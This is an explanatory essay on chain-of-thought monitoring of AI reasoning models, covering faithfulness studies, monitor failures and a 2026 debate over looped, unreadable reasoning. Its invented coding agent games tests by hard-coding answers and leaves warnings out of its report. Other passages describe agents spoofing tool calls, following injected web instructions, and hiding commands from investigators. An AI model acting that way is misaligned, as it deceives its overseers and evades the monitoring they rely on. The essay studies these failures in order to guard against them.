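# Keeping AI failures visible through readable reasoning and transparent architectures

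## How written reasoning makes AI failures visible

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question or takes an action. This text often contains material that never reaches the final answer, such as solutions the model dropped, guesses about what the user wants, and sometimes a plain statement that the model is about to cheat. Developers can store the text, and a monitor (a person or a second model) can then read it alongside the model's actions and flag misbehaviour.

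A failure is visible when a developer can tell from its own records both that the failure happened and what caused it. The developer then has a fair chance of correcting the failure while it is still small. It is unclear how long failures will remain visible in this way. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from the records the monitor can see.

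### Tokens, layers and written working memory

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic that updates the numbers for each token, partly by drawing on the numbers for earlier tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model makes a few hundred forward passes to write a paragraph.

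In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information only travels upward during this process. Layer 40 can use what the layers below it worked out, for the current token and for earlier ones. Layer 1 cannot use anything that layer 96 has just worked out, with one exception: the model reads the token it has just written back in at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, build their case on this fact. If a task needs a longer run of dependent steps than the stack has layers, the intermediate results have to go through the written text at some point. As a rough count, a model with L layers can take about L dependent steps before it writes anything down, and about n × L steps if it writes n tokens along the way. With 96 layers and a thousand tokens, that is 96 steps against 96,000. (Designs with recurrent depth, which run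 the same block of layers several times before each token, raise the first figure without adding any text.)

A model's chain of thought (CoT) serves as its working memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejects the pencil and candle because height and water have little to do with how people make or use them, and settles on the coffee bean. The first model wrote its explanation after committing to an answer, so the explanation played no part in producing it, whereas the reasoning model wrote out its candidates before choosing one.

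How developers train the model matters as much as how they build it. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human text. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can score the result by checking the answer or running the tests. When the score depends only on the result, it doesn't reward or punish any particular wording in the CoT. Korbak and colleagues compare the CoT in this setting to the network's internal numbers, which training shapes only through their contribution to a good result. A CoT may therefore contain things that the developer would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

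When a training score ignores the chain of thought (CoT), the CoT is under less pressure to look helpful and harmless. That pressure was greater in the older practice of asking an ordinary chat model to think aloud, where the thinking was part of the output. But a score that ignores the CoT also does nothing to keep it in readable English. Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to pre-training, when nearly all the training text was written by people for other people.

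### Correction as a loop

Most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) considers whether this process will work for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He argues that where it works, humanity probably survives advanced AI, because people are good at fixing problems they can see. He therefore thinks the danger comes mainly from cases where the process fails.

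Fixing an AI failure is a loop of four steps, each of which depends on what developers can see. First, someone has to notice the failure, which requires a record in which failure looks different from success. Second, someone has to find the cause. Several causes can produce the same behaviour, so this requires a record of what led up to it. Third, the developer changes the training tasks, the reward, the instructions or the tools, and has to know which of these the cause involves. Fourth, the developer checks the change, which requires new records of the same kind that the change hasn't distorted.

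Wentworth's main example of the first step is a software executive who, worried about errors, pays developers for every change that reduces the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers respond by writing software that fails silently. Some real problems may get fixed early on, but nobody sees or works on the rest, so the product slowly gets worse while the dashboard improves. He thinks RL from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours what they rate highly, has the same structure because it selects for behaviour that looks good to raters, including mistakes they systematically overlook. This does not require the model to scheme, and it should happen even in weak systems.

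Wentworth argues from incentives and does not measure how strong the effect is. He considers the objection that large organisations constantly hide problems from themselves and the world has survived. He replies that the hidden problems tend to surface in a disaster, and that past disasters were not big enough to kill everyone. One could also object to treating a feedback loop as either working or failing, since slow or patchy feedback can still be useful. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to the essay, discusses whether careful iteration could turn a somewhat powerful and mostly controlled AI into one that fully accepts correction. Even that post describes trying to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and likely to fail.

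In his essay, Wentworth worries about problems that a model's outputs conceal and about failures where nobody asks the right question. Readable reasoning can help with the first group but does much less for the second. In his example, a model designs a cheap fusion generator for home use, and the user never asks whether the design could also be used to make a bomb. If the model never considered the question either, its chain of thought has no trace of it.

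### An invented example: the agent that special-cased the tests

In an invented case, a company asks a coding agent, a reasoning model with access to files and a terminal, to repair a function that converts durations such as "1h30m" into seconds. Four of the function's twenty tests fail, and the other sixteen only check how it treats malformed input. A few minutes later, all twenty pass and the agent reports that it has fixed the function. But it has added four lines, one for each failing test, such as "if the input is 1h30m, return 5400", so the function still converts every duration outside the tests incorrectly.

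The action log is the record of the agent's tool calls and outputs, without its CoT. It contains everything the agent did, which was to open three files, run the tests, edit one function, run the tests again and send a message. An engineer who looks only at the test results would miss the special cases, but one who reads the edit would spot them at once, so in this instance the log is enough for the first step of the loop. It is not enough for the second, because at least three different histories could have produced exactly the same log.

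| Passage in the CoT (invented) | Cause | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tests want seconds, the documentation says minutes. I can't tell which is right, so I'll return what the tests want." | Contradictory instructions | Correct the documentation; tell the agent to ask when sources conflict | Rerun the task with consistent documentation |
| "A real fix means rewriting the parser. Only these twenty tests count, so I'll hard-code the four." | Training that rewarded passing tests by any means | Add hidden tests to the training tasks | Try new tasks with unseen tests, and search the new CoTs for the same plan |
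| "The parsing library won't install. I'll put in fixed values for now and tell the user at the end." (The final message omits it.) | A missing tool, then an omitted warning | Supply the library; require a list of unfinished work | Run tasks with a library missing on purpose |

Without the CoT, the engineer has to guess the cause, and the natural guess is that the model cheats. That guess leads to the second repair, which would not fix contradictory documentation or a missing library. The CoT can also help the engineer check whether a repair worked. Suppose the developer adds hidden tests to training and special cases disappear from the logs. The agent may now write general solutions, or it may have found a shortcut that the hidden tests miss, leaving the engineer, like Wentworth's executive, with a cleaner dashboard but the same underlying problem. The engineer may be able to tell which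 happened by reading the new CoTs, provided that the developer has not also trained the agent to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found models exploiting flaws in the scoring of their tasks. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes this to misalignment because the systems were aware that users did not want the behaviour and went ahead anyway. Korbak and colleagues collect passages in which models state what they are doing, such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second is especially useful for repair. A log would show the unauthorised payment, but the chain of thought also links it to hostile text on a web page, so the developer knows to look at how the agent treats instructions it finds online.

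### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

The table treats each passage as accurate, but a developer cannot always do that. Whether a CoT deserves trust depends on three properties that people often confuse.

Faithfulness is how far the CoT states the factors that produced the answer. Researchers infer it from behaviour because nobody can yet read a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a test in which a predictor gets the model's answer and CoT for one input and must predict the model's answer to a slightly altered input. If the CoT is faithful, it should help the predictor.

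Legibility is whether a human reader can understand a model's chain of thought (CoT). In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4. A confused or mistaken CoT can still get full marks if a reader can follow it. They separately score coverage, which is whether the CoT contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. A CoT in a language the user does not know scores 0 for legibility but may still score 4 for coverage, because every step would be there once translated. The five models they tested, all from 2025, scored at least 97% on legibility and 95% on coverage. These results cover only hard questions that the models answered correctly, and none of the models was trying to hide anything.

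Monitorability, unlike the other two, depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. The usual test is to change something that shifts the model's answer, such as by planting a hint, and see whether a monitor can detect the influence. Monitorability also depends on which version of the text the monitor reads. Some providers release only a summary of the CoT. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can remove the hesitation and backtracking a monitor needs, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

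METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) shows that a CoT can be monitorable even when it is unfaithful. METR gave models mathematics problems that they could not solve, together with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Under a strict standard, a CoT counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the clue, and the models often failed that standard. In one of METR's made-up illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims in its CoT that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The dream is a false source, but anybody reading the CoT can see that the number did not come from working on the problem.

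METR gave a second model each problem, CoT and answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases of clue use, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the cases without a clue. It still caught about 99% when the clues were so simple that the first model needed no CoT to understand them. These results should be discounted somewhat, because the models mostly ignored the clues by default and METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make them use clues reliably. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention clues more than usual. Still, the CoT was good enough to reveal the failure here, even though it was inaccurate.

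A monitor can also fail when it has all the relevant information. Li and colleagues had models analyse computer code for security flaws and asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jurors saw the code, the CoT, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by one of the models, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program set aside too little memory for it. The jury accepted this, but human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The sample is small, and judging technical correctness is different from spotting an intention to cheat, so we can infer little about cheating in particular from this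 result. It does show that a readable CoT helps a monitor only to the extent that the monitor can evaluate it.

Davies and Bearman put these properties into a chain of five conditions. The CoT must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and the CoT must add something to what the actions alone reveal. METR's result suggests that the faithfulness condition is too strict if it requires complete faithfulness. The last condition is easy to overlook. In the invented example, the CoT helps far more with explaining the special cases than with noticing them, so a study that counted only detections would miss most of its value.

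### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. The first is necessity, since some tasks take more sequential steps than the model can perform in its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write down their steps even when they could manage without doing so.

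The necessity argument is the stronger of the two, because it rests on how the network works. A model that needs the text to carry out a plan cannot leave the text out. METR's data fit this. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without a CoT, METR found only three in which a model plausibly both left out the steps and failed to mention the clue. The argument has gaps, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that some information must pass through the text, but not that a person can understand that information or that it includes the incriminating part. It also covers only behaviour that requires extended reasoning. They think that many of the worst harms require it, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but call the question open.

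A model's propensity to write out its reasoning, whether or not it needs to, covers far more cases than necessity does, but it is much easier to lose. Models have written "Let's hack" in their chain of thought (CoT) when nobody has shown that they needed to. A model might drop this habit without performing any worse if it learns that somebody reads its CoT, or if training pushes it towards shorter CoTs.

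Necessity itself turns out to come in degrees. Earlier studies had caught models leaving out a hint or bias that had swayed them, and a common explanation was that the CoT had not been necessary: the model already had its answer and wrote a justification afterwards. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for omissions which that explanation could not cover. In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a CoT. Then they deleted one fact from the patient's description and compared how often the model got the diagnosis right. If p₁ is the success rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, then

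R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a minimum estimate of the share of correct answers that the fact helped to produce. With success rates of 50% and 40%, for instance, R is 20%. A CoT that reports its main influences should mention the fact as a reason at least that often.

R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field in the record labelled "query on thyroxine". The two facts almost never appeared in the CoTs as reasons. The researchers also tested whether the facts had bypassed the CoT and acted only at the end. They held fixed CoTs written without the fact and added it to the prompt just as the model settled on its answer. The effect shrank to about 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore come from tilting the reasoning, in a way that a reader could not see.

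These are benign influences in models of at most 31 billion parameters, and the score rests on the assumption that anything that systematically shifts the answer is a main factor in it. Still, the finding means that even when a model has to reason in writing, we can't infer that whatever influenced it appears in the text. Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, that monitoring should become reliable when the monitored behaviour itself takes many consecutive forward passes, as long as training has not taught the model to hide it and the model's text stays readable. They have not yet tested this.

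By that rule, the coding agent's decision to hard-code four values is a weak example of necessity. Hard-coding them takes almost no reasoning, so if the agent wrote a sentence admitting its motive, it would do so through propensity, and a later model might make the same edit without writing one. An agent would have much more to keep track of, and more reason to write it down, if it spread its special cases over several files so that a reviewer would miss them and kept its report consistent with the disguise.

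## Four views on whether models must keep reasoning in readable text

If a model can stop writing down its motives, developers have to decide how much they would give up to prevent that. Most researchers who work on the question agree that readable reasoning is useful today, but they disagree about how far preserving it should constrain the design of future models. They debated this publicly in September 2026.

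The debate began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looped layers, in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, explains that researchers sometimes call the output of each loop "neuralese", because the model can reason over it but people can't read it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that confused reporting could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

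TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that both sides had co-written the 2025 position paper on chain of thought (CoT) monitoring. Besides Greenblatt and Pachocki, the position paper's authors include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, all of whom joined the September debate. The paper asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture. It did not specify how large a benefit would justify losing some monitorability, so supporters of a ban and supporters of a trade-off could both sign it.

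### Readable reasoning as a firm design limit

Several experts in Kahn's article feared mainly that OpenAI had made the technique normal, and that other companies would copy it and push it further until people could read none of a model's reasoning. They were less worried about Astra itself.

A developer can deepen a looped model very easily, which is why a small amount of looping alarmed them. The Information linked Astra's design to a paper by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model has two layers that take in the text, a block of four that can loop, and two that produce the output. If the block runs r times, the text passes through

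depth = 2 + 4r + 2

layers before the model writes a token. One run gives 8 layers, 32 runs give 132, and 64 runs would give 260. To get the same increase in an ordinary transformer, the developer would have to build and train a bigger network. Here the developer only changes r, provided the model has learned to make use of the extra runs. Geiping and colleagues encouraged this by varying r at random during training.

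Shlegeris therefore objected less to what OpenAI had done than to what it could now do. He wrote that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it could massively increase the recurrence and destroy CoT monitoring. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI stopped here, others might not. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a long commentary that collects much of the debate, adds an economic reason to expect this. Readable reasoning benefits everyone, not only the company that preserves it, so a company that counts only its own benefit will give up too much readability. If more loops make better models, the industry is unlikely to stop at a few.

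Greenblatt argues that without readable reasoning, investigators would lose evidence they rely on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and Greenblatt led Redwood's investigation. He says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The action log was less reliable because the agents had spoofed tool calls, so the transcript could differ from what had actually run. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes him as saying that an agent with enough hidden reasoning could take this much further. It could hide each real command inside a harmless-looking one, then have its own software run the hidden command and return an output with the real result hidden in it. An investigator would then have a complete log of work that looked harmless. If the agent had to plan this scheme in writing, the investigator would at least have a chance to find the plan.

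Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, expects advanced AIs to be misaligned. He had expected their chains of thought to provide plenty of evidence of this, which would make a sensible response from companies and governments more likely. He thinks that without readable reasoning, the AIs would be just as misaligned but there would be much less evidence of it.

Alex Mallen, another critic of the new architecture, argues that the loss of readable reasoning would be hard to reverse. Models that can reason privately for as long as they like would probably learn concepts that people don't have. Groups of agents would start to exchange neuralese because it is more efficient than English, and by then a company would have to give up a great deal to go back. Redwood Research (2026) had raised a similar worry in June. Human text keeps written reasoning close to human patterns of thought, so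 a model that does most of its reasoning without writing might drift away from them. Such a model might be more likely to scheme, as well as harder to read.

The main reply is that looping is just another way to add layers. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The data pass through eight layers in all, so on this argument the looped model has no more room for a hidden plan than an ordinary eight-layer model. Developers had been adding layers for years (GPT-3 had twice as many as GPT-2), and nobody had called it a threat to oversight. By that reasoning, Pachocki's factor of two looks fairly mild. Larsen called it great news, and Nanda said that twice GPT-4's effective layers did not worry him much, although he was worried about a gradual move towards many loops. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth,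 so outsiders cannot calculate the number of effective layers from the ratio.

This reply answers the complaint about Astra better than the complaint about precedent. Companies may not keep adding loops. Astral Codex Ten notes that repeating a layer gives the model no new room for knowledge, and that each loop uses computing power that could have gone to more written reasoning. Developers also don't yet know how to train a model to reason through a whole problem in neuralese, since models learn to think step by step largely from human text. If these obstacles last, companies may stop at a few loops. If somebody overcomes them, companies will have much more to lose by agreeing to a limit than they do now, which is a reason to agree on one early.

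The advocates have been less definite about where the limit should be. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and said it would need careful technical specifications and political will. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, published on 10 September 2026, would first have companies report the opaque serial depth of their models. This measure, from Google DeepMind, is the length of the longest chain of dependent computing steps a model can take without writing readable text. Outside evaluators would verify the figures without having to see the designs, possibly through staff interviews and a channel for whistleblowers. The reports would also cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, because abandoning an architecture costs a company less before it has scaled it up.

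Redwood also wants each company to publish how it plans to trade off performance against monitorability. Redwood thereby accepts that companies will make some such tradeoffs, so its proposal is milder than the alarm raised the week before. The proposal sets no limit on these tradeoffs, but it would give others the information they need to set one.

### Readable reasoning as one safeguard among several

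In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues already gave a reason not to treat readability as absolute. Their example is process supervision, in which a developer trains on the reasoning itself as well as the result. This may teach the model to write what the supervisor wants to read, but they also find it plausible, "though far from clear", that it could make models reason in much safer ways. If it improved alignment dramatically and reduced monitorability only slightly, they think a developer might reasonably accept the loss, which a rule to preserve the CoT in all circumstances would forbid.

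In a talk on the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says developers got readable reasoning by luck, because their models happened to learn from natural language and then learned to reason in it. This opportunity may not last, so he wants researchers to use it now and try to prolong it.

OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* distinguishes alignment from control, which means detecting and stopping a model when it misbehaves. The paper calls for both because aligned models still misbehave occasionally. For large-scale external deployment, Astra's system card, the safety document released with the model, calls the model's underlying alignment "the main lever for avoiding misalignment harm" and says that nothing can substitute for it. Monitoring adds visibility into misbehaviour and a further layer of protection.

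In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) seems to rank the two the other way round. He writes that the ability to check alignment techniques is "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves", and calls CoT monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking them. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI relies on alignment to prevent harm from a deployed model and on monitoring to find out whether the alignment worked.

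It needs to find out because, in Pachocki's view, nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations. He describes two main ways of training for alignment and thinks both can fail for this reason. One is to reward actions that fit a written specification. This works well on average, but depends on training having covered the right situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while doing other things that were clearly out of bounds. The other is to build on the good behaviour a model picked up from its pre-training data. A model trained this way and then pushed hard to achieve difficult goals can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

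Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring appeals to him because it should scale with the model, as long as training rewards only outcomes and so gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its text. He accepts that a model may not write down tendencies it can act on without reasoning, but the monitor still covers what the model can do only by reasoning in text. Suppose a model can do five-minute tasks without a CoT and ten-hour tasks with one. Any plan that needs the longer reasoning has to be worked out in the text. If a later model can do two-hour tasks without a CoT, the monitor covers a smaller part of what the model can do, even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything.

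OpenAI hid the CoT of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users so that nobody would later feel pressure to make the text presentable. Pachocki says the company also wanted to stop others from training their models on it, but that this mattered less. He nevertheless reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for several reasons. Agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, much of which OpenAI has to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training lets them do more without writing anything.

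Architecture is not among these causes. A commentary on *An Alien Mind* criticises the essay for not mentioning recurrent depth, even to dismiss it. The commentary also notes that public discussion of CoT monitoring now appears throughout the text on which models train, so they may learn that somebody reads their reasoning. Pachocki had said a few days earlier that the trend did not depend on architecture changes, but outsiders couldn't check this without details of the design.

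Pachocki proposes limiting the pace of development. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns, followed by mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce. He thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AIs, but he does not think this excuses recklessness. Slowing down has an advantage over a rule about architecture because it can address lost monitorability whatever the cause, including the causes on his list that do not involve loops. But someone has to decide how much loss is too much. OpenAI promises in the system card that it will let monitoring get worse only up to "a limit", unless it finds other ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in new situations. Gizmodo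 observes that OpenAI does not explain how it would define the limit.

OpenAI's position is also somewhat circular. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that OpenAI uses Astra's chains of thought as key evidence that Astra is well aligned, in the same document that reports a drop in their monitorability. If alignment is the main safeguard, and the evidence for it comes partly from the CoT, then losing the CoT weakens confidence in both alignment and CoT monitoring. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, acknowledges this dependence, calling CoT monitoring a core part of the company's strategy that has "no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. He also says that the monitors OpenAI uses in practice, which see actions as well as reasoning, still work reliably. OpenAI can therefore lose some monitorability without immediately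 losing its ability to catch misbehaviour, but it would know less about why the misbehaviour happened.

These two camps are also closer than their quarrel suggested. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trains a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at full scale would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that he would love companies to commit to never doing so, but he added that "this day is not today". He and Greenblatt mostly want the same limit on what companies train, but disagree about how close Astra has come to it.

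### Readable reasoning as weak evidence

Barez and colleagues are more sceptical in their 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. On this view, both camps above trust the text too much. A CoT can be fluent and sensible but leave out what drove the decision, as Bürger and colleagues found with the patient's sex in their diagnosis test. Readers who take it for an explanation may trust a model more than they would with no explanation.

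AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that a monitor did worse when it saw the CoT in a security simulation, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full CoT. Plausibly, reading the reasoning made the monitor less suspicious, but OpenAI does not explain the difference or give the number of records in its account of the test. AISI also warns that models from one family may share blind spots. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports the opposite effect in OpenAI's own tests, where a weaker monitor did better with access to the CoT. Since the CoT can help or hurt, a developer would have to test its own monitor with and without it to find out which.

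A model can also benefit from written reasoning without writing anything incriminating. OpenAI had suggested that Astra could mostly evade monitors only on tasks that needed no CoT. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* responds by comparing the model to a revolutionary who keeps a notebook that the secret police will read. He won't write down the plot, but he can still write down train times, which leaves him less to remember while he works out the plot in his head.

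It helps to separate what an admission tells a monitor from what silence tells it. Suppose that a model cheats on 10% of tasks, that it writes about cheating in 60% of those cases, and that the monitor sees similar language in 1% of honest cases. These numbers are invented. When the monitor finds such language, the probability of cheating is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 87%.

When it finds none, the probability falls from 10% to about 4%, which is not low enough to rule out cheating. Suppose a later model writes about cheating in only 10% of the cases where it cheats. An admission still raises the probability to about 53%, but finding no admission lowers it only to 9%. The CoT is then almost useless for ruling out cheating, though the rare admission is still a useful warning. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that where a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring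 does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety and could create a false sense of it.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, is glad that people tried to protect the chain of thought but thinks it was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop. He wrote that strategies that depend on it staying legible are "definitely doomed", and that getting everyone to coordinate around something so brittle is about the worst safety strategy he can imagine. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break a useful tool early, especially with no replacement ready. He also denied that the technique was fundamentally unsound, since researchers, many of them at OpenAI, have worked out how to measure when it can be trusted. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, agreed with Achiam that the technique was fragile but thought it insane to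 abandon it early.

Other researchers think the sceptics have leaned too heavily on unfaithfulness. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) claimed some credit for their safety team at Google DeepMind in moving the field away from beliefs based on how often chains of thought (CoTs) are unfaithful. METR's finding that a CoT can misstate its source and still expose the use of a clue supports them. The sceptical argument seems strongest as advice that a developer should investigate when a CoT looks bad but not relax much when it looks good. It is a poor reason to build models that produce no readable text, because developers would then have less evidence and even less reason for confidence. Achiam's worry about dependence is harder to dismiss, since a company that plans its safety work around the CoT may put off developing other safety methods.

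### Latent reasoning with other forms of oversight

Geiping and colleagues make one of the two arguments for letting models reason without text, which is that it could make them more capable. In latent reasoning, the model carries its intermediate steps in the network's internal numbers. They think it wasteful to reduce each computationally intensive internal step to a single written token before the next step can begin. Latent reasoning might also let a model consider several directions at once, where text forces it to take one at a time. They hope it would also capture kinds of human thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning, physical intuition and planning movements.

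Geiping and colleagues also have practical motives. A developer does not need to write or collect long examples of worked reasoning, because the model can learn to use its loops from ordinary training data. The model needs less memory because it does not have to store thousands of tokens of reasoning. It also does more arithmetic per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network), so the chips spend less time passing data to one another. The researchers also hope that a small network that computes a lot will learn general methods for solving problems, where a larger one might memorise answers. They trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning tests rose as it looped more, sometimes dramatically, up to a computing load equal to that of a 50-billion-parameter model.

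In that experiment, looping saved parameters and memory but used more computing. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which would matter a great deal to business customers who complain about the cost of AI. Hidden reasoning would also make it harder for competitors to train their models on a company's reasoning text. Geiping and colleagues present latent reasoning as an addition to written reasoning, with loops, text and network size as separate ways to improve a model. Their argument doesn't require developers to abolish the CoT, but a developer who could get the same performance from loops would have less reason to generate the text.

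The other half of the case is that overseers can read a model's internals directly. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, and who stresses that this is not the company's position, says the CoT is a by-product of current training methods and will break at some point. He thinks models must remain monitorable, even if they stop reasoning in readable text. He predicts that within a year, monitors that use mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what a network's internal numbers represent) will be at least as good as CoT monitors. He also notes that every model already does some unreadable computation in each forward pass, and that new models do it better every few months, so a taboo on neuralese can't keep all reasoning readable.

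Some early results show how this might work. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), Ramjee studied a latent-reasoning model with a backdoor, a planted trigger for bad behaviour. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, detected misaligned reasoning even when the model's output looked fine. Other researchers have trained a decoder alongside a model to translate each internal state into a written step, or used the model's own vocabulary to interpret the states. One such method, designed for mathematics, recovered some of the intermediate calculations.

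These methods are hard to verify when the ground truth is unknown. A researcher can check a decoded calculation against the correct one, and can train a probe on a deliberately planted backdoor, but has no known answer to check against when a model develops a motive by itself. The CoT avoids part of this problem because investigators can read it without knowing in advance what to look for, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* adds that an ordinary person can understand a passage of reasoning and be alarmed by it, while a chart of internal features would persuade far fewer people. This bears on Larsen's hope that visible misalignment would persuade governments to act.

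Greenblatt does not expect strong, working interpretability within a year. He thinks internal methods could still overtake CoT monitoring in that time, but simply because the CoT might lose nearly all its value, which he does not find reassuring. He also finds it "spooky" to depend on one AI to decode another's hidden states. Charles Foster, another participant, said that people who want to rely on such methods need to develop, prove and scale them. Pachocki hopes to combine CoT monitoring with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals, which would add a source of evidence while keeping the one OpenAI already has.

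Developers are already trying other designs, though the interpretability question remains unsettled. Google DeepMind has trained and openly released DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that, like looped transformers, refines its work over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines the model's transparency.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how much a CoT reveals. If serious misbehaviour usually leaves traces in the text, even when the text misreports what the model relied on, then giving up readable reasoning would lose a valuable safeguard, and the sceptics are asking too much of it. If models can leave the harmful part of their reasoning unwritten, a firm limit would protect something less valuable than its advocates think. Settling this would require tests on tasks that resemble real misbehaviour, since a model has little reason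 to conceal its use of a hint in a quiz.

The effect of training on the text also matters. Pachocki's bet depends on developers being able to avoid rewarding a model for what it writes in its reasoning, and he admits that the boundary between rewarded and unrewarded text is blurring as agents communicate more with people and one another. If rewards shape the reasoning anyway, a rule about architecture will not keep the CoT reliable. Process supervision, which Korbak and colleagues wanted to leave open as an option, might then either contribute to the damage or help repair it.

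On architecture, people disagree about whether loops are fundamentally different from extra layers and whether large numbers of loops are worth running. Redwood Research suggests that developers could investigate this by comparing how much a new design improves a model's performance without a CoT to how much it improves performance overall. If performance without a CoT rose much more than past models would suggest, the design would be moving reasoning out of the readable CoT.

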